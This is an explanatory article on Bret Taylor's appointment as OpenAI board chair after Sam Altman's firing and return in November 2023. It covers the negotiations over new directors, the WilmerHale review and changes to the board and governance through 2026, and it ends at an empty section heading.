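# Bret Taylor's appointment as chair of OpenAI's board in November 2023

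## Why OpenAI needed a new board

In November 2023 Bret Taylor, an American software executive, became chair of the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, at the end of a five-day crisis. On Friday 17 November OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats as part of the deal. The new board had three members: Taylor, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal and stayed on. OpenAI called them its "initial board" because they were to recruit the other members.

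The directors who fired Altman had the legal power to do it, and nobody outside the boardroom could vote them out. They still lost, partly because of how they fired him and partly because OpenAI had become, by 2023, a charity whose main asset was a company that depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on employees who could leave.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders, among them Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, set out to develop artificial intelligence for the public benefit, free of any need to make a profit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything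 above the cap belonged to the charity. The charity's board governed the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive.

Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation of loyalty and care) to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's directors faced no such vote, as Confino explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023). The company's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Investors and employees agreed in writing that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

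The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally from firing Altman, the usual concern about directors' loyalty. It thought the harder questions were whose interests the directors should have weighed, and whether the law lets a board put "all of humanity" first when nobody can readily say what humanity's interests are. The California Attorney General (2025) later agreed with OpenAI on more conventional wording, which also doesn't mention investors and says the charity's directors owe their duties to the charity, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

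Microsoft was the largest of those investors. It put in $1 billion in 2019, agreed to up to $2 billion more in 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023. It had no seat on the board, but court files reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire show that it could block "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. The nonprofit board still chose the chief executive, and OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) describes its power to remove one as "complete, unchecked".

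The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California, made every director a "member" of the corporation, a role comparable to a shareholder's. Only members could elect or remove directors. A bare majority could remove a director by written consent, with or without cause, and without holding a meeting or notifying the other members.

Every director was due 48 hours' notice of a board meeting by phone or email, and the board could act without meeting only if all the directors consented in writing. A majority therefore could not surprise the chief executive by calling a meeting without telling him. It could, however, use its powers as members to remove him and any ally from the board, and the remaining directors could then give the unanimous consent needed to act without meeting. OpenAI had probably amended these rules by 2023, since they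 allowed at most seven directors and the 2019 board had eight. But The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published in the week after the firing, described the same majority power to add and remove directors.

### Four votes out of six

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, the venture investor who co-founded LinkedIn, left in March because his investments might conflict with his duties. Shivon Zilis, another investor, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, also left that year. The remaining directors looked for replacements and talked to Taylor, among others, but could not agree on anyone, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. Fortune (2023) judged the remaining board small and inexperienced.

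The departures also shrank the board from nine members to six, so removing a director took four votes instead of five. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in the company: D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. When Sutskever sided with the independent directors, they had enough votes to remove a director.

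The four directors moved quickly and in secret. According to Platformer's sources, they expected Altman to muster enormous resources against them and wanted to finish before he found out. On the evening of 16 November they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. Microsoft learned of the decision from Murati ten to fifteen minutes before Altman did. At noon Pacific time on Friday, the directors told Altman and published their statement. They also removed Brockman as chair and from the board, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours.

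The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the statement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The statement included no example, and a week later, after Altman had returned, the public still had no more specific explanation.

Fuller accounts came from sworn testimony, much of it in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Toner testified that Altman's management routinely left directors uninformed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Jurors also watched a former director's recorded testimony about a "toxic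 culture of lying", according to Atkins's *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (2026). Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Several senior researchers resigned on Friday night. On Saturday 18 November investors began pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ him and anyone who followed him. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, wanted them back, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft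 would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

On Monday the staff answered with an open letter, telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that the signatories might leave for the Microsoft subsidiary, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. In the text, published in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they demanded that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that all current directors resign and Altman and Brockman return. By that night 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

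The directors' legal position had hardly changed. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining board members, so they still had a majority, and no investor could remove them. But most of the company's employees were threatening to leave, and Microsoft made that threat credible. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on, and could have withheld it. Employees also stood to lose money, because Altman's firing had endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

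The letter's most quoted accusation was that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who owe their duty to a mission can reasonably imagine cases where the company ought to close. But the threat was weak here, because the same people would have gone on building the same kind of systems inside Microsoft, where the charity's directors had no say. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

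Under OpenAI's bylaws, only sitting directors could elect new ones, so a lawful handover needed the votes of the four who had fired Altman. This let them win some concessions. Altman's side had first wanted every director gone, according to Platformer, but settled for a deal in which D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and the new board would commission an investigation. Agreeing on who the new directors would be took longer.

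Witnesses at the 2026 trial accused the board of following bad legal advice when it removed Altman, but specialists interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause of the board's problems. Fan and Nguyen (2025) similarly argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the board had few means of checking a dominant chief executive and no clear accountability to anyone outside. That seems right but incomplete, because the directors' secrecy also caused problems. It helped them get the vote through, but it left them with no prepared case to present to staff, who admired Altman and heard almost nothing to explain why he had to go.

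### The three who came in

Taylor, then 43, had a record that both sides could accept. He had helped create Google Maps and then co-founded FriendFeed, a social network whose "like" button Facebook adopted after buying the company in 2009. The next year he became Facebook's chief technology officer. He later became co-chief executive of Salesforce, the business software company. In 2023 he left that job and co-founded Sierra, a start-up that makes AI agents for companies.

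Taylor's time at Twitter was his closest preparation for OpenAI. He chaired its board in 2022, when Musk offered $44 billion for the company and then tried to back out. The board sued to make him complete the purchase. Meyer recounts in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* (2025) that Taylor, more than Twitter's chief executive, dealt with Musk through the court battle, and that he kept his public statements few and calm while Musk posted furiously. Musk gave in, and the sale closed in October 2022. A chief executive whose board Taylor had served on described him as the person who would "take the emotion out of this".

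Taylor's experience on Twitter's board would only partly carry over to OpenAI, where the chair would have no shareholders to answer to and no price in a signed deal to enforce. Twitter's directors had both, so it was fairly clear what success would look like for them.

Summers, 68, had been US treasury secretary from 1999 to 2001 and later president of Harvard, and he sat on the boards of the payments company Block and the training company Skillsoft. He had no background in building AI, but he had been speaking about its economic effects. "ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class," he wrote in an April 2023 post, quoted in a Reuters profile of the new directors on TechCentral. He resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

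D'Angelo, 39, had been on OpenAI's board since 2018. He was the only one of the three who knew first-hand what the former board had seen and why it had acted. Earlier, he had been Facebook's chief technology officer until 2008, before Taylor held the same post, and had then founded Quora.

### What they had to do

The new board's first job was to find up to six more directors, and its second was to establish what had happened. OpenAI (2023) announced that by 8 December Taylor and Summers had formed a special committee to oversee a review of the firing and had hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The board also had to address the rules, which had allowed four people to remove a chief executive without warning his largest backer. Nadella, who told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad," was already asking for changes.

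The new directors also had to supervise Altman, whose staff had just shown that they would leave with him. Mak Yuen Teen, who studies corporate governance at the National University of Singapore, told Reuters he doubted that any board could. "The danger is the board becomes a rubber stamp," he said.

When Taylor became chair, he wrote that he already had many commitments and meant to step away once the "transitional tasks" were done (Taylor, 2023). Three years later, OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists him as chair.

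## How the three directors were chosen

OpenAI's directors already knew Taylor when they fired Altman, because they had talked to him earlier in 2023 about one of the board's empty seats. By the next day, Saturday 18 November, investors who wanted Altman back were also considering Taylor, among others, as a replacement board member, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (2023). Taylor seems to have been easy to agree on, but choosing the other directors took until Tuesday.

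### The talks that failed

On Sunday 19 November, interim chief executive Murati, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap were pressing OpenAI's directors to resign and reinstate Altman. Altman was willing to return if the existing directors left. They had agreed in principle to go, Fortune (2023) reported, but would not formally resign, and they were vetting candidates to succeed them. Taylor already looked likely to be one of the new directors. Not resigning yet was sensible, because the directors would have had no say in choosing their successors once they had left.

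D'Angelo was trying to assemble a new board that day, but Altman and Nadella rejected the "configuration" he wanted, according to The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026). Murati then texted Altman that the directors were sure of their decision and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back." If Altman was describing their position correctly, the directors had been open to his return, and the makeup of the board was at least part of what prevented it. By the end of the night, Shear had the job and Nadella had announced that Altman was joining Microsoft.

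The search for directors continued anyway. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and a close friend of Altman's, was one of several Silicon Valley executives advising Altman in his talks with the board. The group contacted a long list of people in technology, including Taylor, the entrepreneur Eric Ries and the former director Will Hurd, according to Semafor's *Wide search for new OpenAI directors underway*. OpenAI's staff had asked for Taylor and Hurd in Monday's open letter.

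### The messages of 21 November

Much of what the public knows about the last day of bargaining comes from a text thread between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Nadella added Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, partway through, and the thread later became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. GeekWire first described a version with the names of the unsuccessful candidates hidden, and most of those names became public when Nadella testified in May 2026.

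On Tuesday morning Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish." Later he wrote that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five, and that Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person and "you three". Altman confirmed Summers and said the other seats were "still up in air." "You three" probably included Altman, which would mean he still hoped for a seat that morning and gave it up within hours.

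Altman then asked whether one candidate would be acceptable to Microsoft, and Nadella answered "No." Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, but dropped the suggestion after Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported.

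The reason Nadella gave was Microsoft's competition with Google and Amazon, though a tie to Google might also have been a problem for OpenAI, since the two companies were rivals. His colleagues did not worry about ties to Microsoft. The people they favoured included Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Leslie Kilgore, a former Netflix executive who had sat on LinkedIn's board.

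GeekWire listed the other suggestions from the unredacted thread, and most were people who had run large companies. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, formerly of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, whom he described as "solid, thoughtful, calm." Scott thought Belinda Johnson, Airbnb's former chief operating officer, would be "great," and added a longer list that included the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, an offer he called "not really serious," and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

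Musk's lawyer asked Nadella at the trial why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing, so he had proposed mostly general business leaders.

None of them ended up on the first board. Later that day the plan changed from five directors to three, and Altman asked the group to consider Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his firing. Smith objected that the plan was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial". Smith had reason to worry, because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and Taylor was the candidate Altman's supporters had asked for. If those two disagreed about Altman,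 Summers would have the deciding vote.

Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, given his conversations with Summers and the position they were in. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number so he could call him that night.

It is unclear what time this exchange took place. GeekWire reports that the three names emerged "by evening" but puts a later message, in which Altman thanked the group for their "partnership and trust", at 2:38 p.m. Both times can't be right if everything happened on Tuesday. Perhaps the three names were ready by early afternoon in California, which would still fit Nadella's plan to call Summers "tonight". Or Altman may have sent his thanks on Wednesday, when the deal was public. The messages about the three names must have come before Altman's reinstatement,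 because he was still asking whether Microsoft could live with the terms of his return, although Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* places the discussion of new directors after it.

### The deal

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with an agreement "in principle" to replace part of the board (TechCentral, *This is the new OpenAI board*, 2023). The next day, 22 November, Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo was the only existing director sure to stay and that negotiations over McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were continuing.

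The former board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever had prepared the report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but he said at the trial that he voted to bring him back because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he testified, meaning a last desperate attempt (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

The new board formally took over on 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to its staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman thanked the departing directors, and thanked Shear for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the outcome. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner wished "the incoming board of Adam, Bret, and Larry all the best".

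Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. In return, the fourth, D'Angelo, kept his seat, Altman and Brockman gave up theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation overseen by directors he could not outvote. How long Altman stayed off the board depended on the three directors, who were to appoint the rest of the board and could act by a majority of two. They gave him his seat back in March 2024.

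Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it did get an observer's place. The morning after the deal, Meyer (2023) judged in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that the company had kept its most important AI partner without having to hire 770 people.

Taylor had the advantage of being neither a stranger nor an obvious partisan to anyone involved. The directors had considered him before the crisis. Investors, Altman's advisers and the staff had all since settled on him, and appointing someone the staff had asked for made it easier for employees to stay. His record at Twitter probably helped with the former directors in particular. They were handing over oversight of a chief executive they did not trust, and Taylor had recently chaired a board that sued Elon Musk rather than let him back out of a deal.

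Smith's messages show that Summers was harder for Altman's side to accept. That may have been part of his appeal to the former directors, who needed at least one of D'Angelo's new colleagues to be someone whose vote Altman couldn't count on.

### Who did the choosing

In 2024 Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that the former board had asked them to serve. Taylor was more cautious when he testified two years later, saying that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). That is legally correct, because only the outgoing board could have elected the new directors.

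The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman had been closely involved in selecting Taylor and Summers. His own statements support this. He told Microsoft that he had been talking to Summers before the deal was done, and his advisers had approached Taylor. In his message of 29 November, he thanked Taylor, Summers, Hurd and Chesky for having "put their lives on hold" to help. Chesky had been on Altman's side in the negotiation.

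Altman may not have picked the board he wanted. GeekWire writes that he "proposed" the three names, but in the messages he seems to be weighing an offer, one he would "accept" but thought was "bullshit". He had started the day discussing a board of five, and it is hard to see why he would have given one of only three seats to a director who had just fired him. Most likely, Altman was passing on terms that Shear had worked out with the directors and checking whether Microsoft would object. The invitation could then have come from the former board, as Taylor and Summers say, after Altman had talked to both sides about whom he could tolerate.

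Musk's lawyers attributed a much larger role to Microsoft. After Nadella testified, Marc Toberoff told reporters that a giant for-profit corporation had been "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit", and that Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving them. Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his advice. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had suggested 13 or 14 people, and the board initially selected none of them. Nadella answered "None" when asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had disregarded its recommendations.

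Microsoft's executives got none of their candidates onto the first board, and Summers joined it despite Smith's objection. Desmond-Hellmann, one of their candidates, became a director only in March 2024, when the new board expanded. GeekWire's phrase "shadow veto" describes Microsoft's role in the thread better than "choosing" does, because Altman asked for Microsoft's consent to candidates and did not get it for Greene or Gordon. But his side of the conversation does not show whether the former directors would have elected either of them.

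Nadella's defence is weaker on whether he put pressure on the directors. His offer to employ all of OpenAI's staff was much harder for them to ignore than his opinion of Diane Greene. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the charity's mission. She said it made the staff's threats to leave more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage" to demand his job back. She and Nadella can both be right, since she was describing the effect of the job offer and he was answering questions about a list of names.

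The witnesses differ more directly over what Nadella asked for. McCauley said Nadella had wanted things put back as they were, while Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to CNBC's reporting in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. By Tuesday he hardly needed to demand it, because if the former directors refused every deal, they would be left in charge of a company with almost no staff. They could still have voted down any slate, and that power best explains why D'Angelo had a seat on the board and Altman did not.

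## What the board promised and what it did

The new board took over on 29 November 2023. In a message to staff that day, which OpenAI published, Taylor said the board would recruit more directors, with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy", and give Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. He also promised that the board would stabilise the company, partly by setting up an independent committee of directors to oversee a review of the firing. It would improve the governance structure so that users, customers, employees and partners could trust that OpenAI would "continue to thrive".

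Taylor set no deadlines, and only the review had an obvious end. His aim for governance was also rather different from the former board's. He wanted a structure that would help the company thrive, which may do little to help directors find out what their chief executive is doing.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers sat on the special committee without D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman and so was a witness to the events under review. They interviewed several law firms before choosing two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin.

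WilmerHale's review took three months. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. They briefed the committee several times. The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to bring back Altman and Brockman, and on 8 March 2024 Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders. Unless the directors elected that day had already taken their seats, the full board consisted only of the committee and D'Angelo. His agreement still carries some weight, because he had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier.

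The committee published a summary of a few paragraphs. WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between the former board and Altman had led to the firing. It ruled out as causes any concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. The directors had expected Altman's removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

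Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took this to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. WilmerHale's wording is weaker. A chief executive can give a board good reason to dismiss him without making dismissal necessary, and the summary does not rule out that Altman gave the board such a reason.

The summary also leaves out whether Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the former board's public statement, which accused him of not being "consistently candid", had "accurately recounted" the directors' decision and reasons. So the directors had given their real reason for firing him. The lawyers may have formed a view on whether the accusation was true, but the committee did not publish one. As Gerut pointed out, the summary did not explain where the loss of trust had come from, which was much of what readers would have wanted to learn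 from an investigation.

### The missing report

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and had never written the longer report that a summary normally implies. Farrow brought up the review in an interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, while talking about cases where people inside OpenAI felt things were "covered up or deliberately not documented".

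*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages in which many current and former employees told the magazine that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person whom the magazine described as having direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

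Lawyers can have a legitimate reason to report orally, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand written documents, and OpenAI did end up in court with Musk. But an oral report leaves later directors with nothing to read. Since Summers resigned in November 2025, Taylor has been the only member of the special committee still on the board. WilmerHale presumably kept notes, and the documents it reviewed should still exist, so a determined board could reconstruct much of the inquiry. Until it does, newer directors must rely heavily on what Taylor and anyone else who heard the briefings remember.

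Accounts also differ on how much the lawyers investigated. According to thezvi's account of the article, Altman got Taylor and Summers to limit the inquiry to narrow claims of possible crimes, and thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". OpenAI described a much broader inquiry, in which WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the former board and others that the firm identified itself.

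WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, which suggests that the investigation was real. But lawyers can gather evidence widely and then answer only a narrow question for their client. OpenAI's announcement does not include the committee's instructions to WilmerHale, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

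In May 2024, after the investigation had closed, Toner discussed the firing at length on The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but eventually all four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She also denied that a technological advance had frightened them, which fits WilmerHale's findings. That month, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

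OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Fortune (2024), and cited WilmerHale's list of concerns that had not led to the firing. Taylor and Summers responded in The Economist that both women had given "ample input" to the review and that its findings rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made replacing Altman necessary. They also wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company.

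This did not answer Toner's main accusation, that Altman had deceived the board. WilmerHale's list covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not to directors. Taylor and Summers's own experience of Altman is relevant to whether he should have kept his job in 2024, but it is weak evidence about his behaviour before November 2023, because a chief executive who has just been fired and reinstated has a strong reason to be open with the people investigating him.

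Taylor and Summers also overstated WilmerHale's finding on safety. WilmerHale described the directors' motives but did not publish a finding on whether a safety concern could have justified the firing. Trust and safety are also hard to separate at an AI company. According to The New Yorker, Microsoft gave users in India an early ChatGPT model although it had not finished a mandatory safety check. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left a meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. A director could reasonably treat that as a problem of candour, safety, or both.

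### New directors

The board began to grow on the day it announced the end of the review. It elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also got his seat back. Gerut reported that Brockman would rejoin the board, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return. The confusion may have arisen because the board expressed confidence in both men's leadership.

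Before these appointments, the board had had no women for more than three months. OpenAI said the new directors had backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance, and had led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation. None specialised in AI safety, although Taylor had named safety as one of the fields the board would cover.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo |
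| March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join; Altman returns |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins |
| By October 2025 | Zico Kolter joins |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Nakasone is a retired general who led the US National Security Agency, according to Peters in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*. Kolter, a computer scientist, now chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. The other new members came from finance. Ogunlesi runs an infrastructure investment fund and is a senior executive at the asset manager BlackRock, according to The Verge's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*. Vélez founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. The OpenAI Foundation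 said the two bankers had used technology to widen access to financial services. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw their appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

Simo moved from overseeing the company to helping run it. By April 2026 she was OpenAI's head of AGI deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the broadly capable AI that OpenAI was founded to build. OpenAI no longer lists her among its independent directors.

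Christiano is the clearest example of the safety expertise Taylor had promised, and he joined the board almost three years later. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

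He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. He can still help oversee the company's safety and security practices, because the safety committee he joined belongs to the Foundation and covers the whole organisation.

### New rules

In March 2024 the board adopted governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous whistleblower line for employees and contractors. It also created new committees, including one on mission and strategy. OpenAI's announcement gives almost no detail about any of them.

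The whistleblower line did address a problem from 2023. According to thezvi, Sutskever had collected seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman and Brockman, and he sent them to directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. An anonymous line might give worried executives a safer way to raise concerns, if the reports reach directors without passing through management.

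Two months later, it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company and put their vested equity at risk if they did. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to avoid losing his equity. According to Hetzner, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. If he did not know, he could not have told the board, however forthcoming he was. Directors need sources of information about a company other than its chief executive, and the whistleblower line was at least a start.

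WilmerHale had faulted the former directors for acting without giving notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. An obvious remedy would have been a rule requiring those steps before the board could dismiss a chief executive. The new guidelines may contain such a rule, but OpenAI did not announce one.

Oversight of safety changed more visibly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control highly advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. When Nakasone joined the board the next month, Peters described the board's safety group as led by Altman, so the chief executive was leading the group meant to check his own company's safety work. Kolter now chairs it, which is a clear improvement.

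Other senior figures left besides Leike, including Sutskever and Murati, who each founded an AI company. Taylor had promised to stabilise OpenAI. The board kept the company together under Altman but lost several of the people who knew most about the disputes behind the crisis.

### Microsoft leaves the boardroom

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the board in July 2024. It told OpenAI that it had gained insight into the board's work over seven months of attending meetings "without compromising its independence", and that it was now confident in the company's direction. Apple, which planned to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, had reportedly been about to get a similar seat but did not take it. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

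Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing*, suggested that regulatory scrutiny was another reason for the change. European officials had dropped an inquiry into whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI but were now reviewing AI partnerships more broadly, and British and American regulators were also paying close attention. A retired board chair had also written to Meyer to ask how directors could speak candidly in front of a major customer. Even without a vote, an observer might hear the directors discuss how to negotiate with the observer's own company. Regular meetings could still give Microsoft the warning it had wanted after Altman's surprise firing, without putting its representative in the boardroom.

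### The restructuring

By the end of 2024 OpenAI was planning a much larger change to its governance than any the board had announced that March. It wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into an independent company with control over its technology, and the nonprofit would have to receive fair compensation. Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024) placed Taylor at the centre of the conflict, since he was responsible for the nonprofit's interests while the company was trying to escape the nonprofit's control. In December he said he wanted the nonprofit to have more independence and resources.

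The final version of the restructuring left the charity in control. OpenAI completed it on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in OpenAI Group worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The New Yorker put the Foundation's stake at 26 per cent. Neowin reported in *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* that the Foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI's risks.

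The Foundation also kept the power to appoint and replace the Group's directors, so the legal authority that the former board used in 2023 survives in a new form. The old cap on investors' profits is gone. OpenAI says that ordinary shares give it a structure for raising capital and attracting staff, while thezvi objects that investors received their uncapped profits "in exchange for nothing".

### A temporary chair

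Taylor originally planned to leave the board after the "transitional tasks". He announced this in November 2023, having already told the other directors and OpenAI's management. He did not define those tasks, but his post listed the board's priorities as stabilising the company, recruiting directors and improving governance procedures.

By March 2024 the review was over, the board had four more members and the new procedures were in place. Taylor could reasonably have left then, though he could also have argued that the board still lacked enough safety expertise. The restructuring later gave him another reason to stay, because a new chair would have taken over during negotiations about the charity's future. That reason no longer applied after October 2025, and he has since taken on more responsibility. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, Taylor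 chaired both its board and the Group's.

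## How independent the new board was

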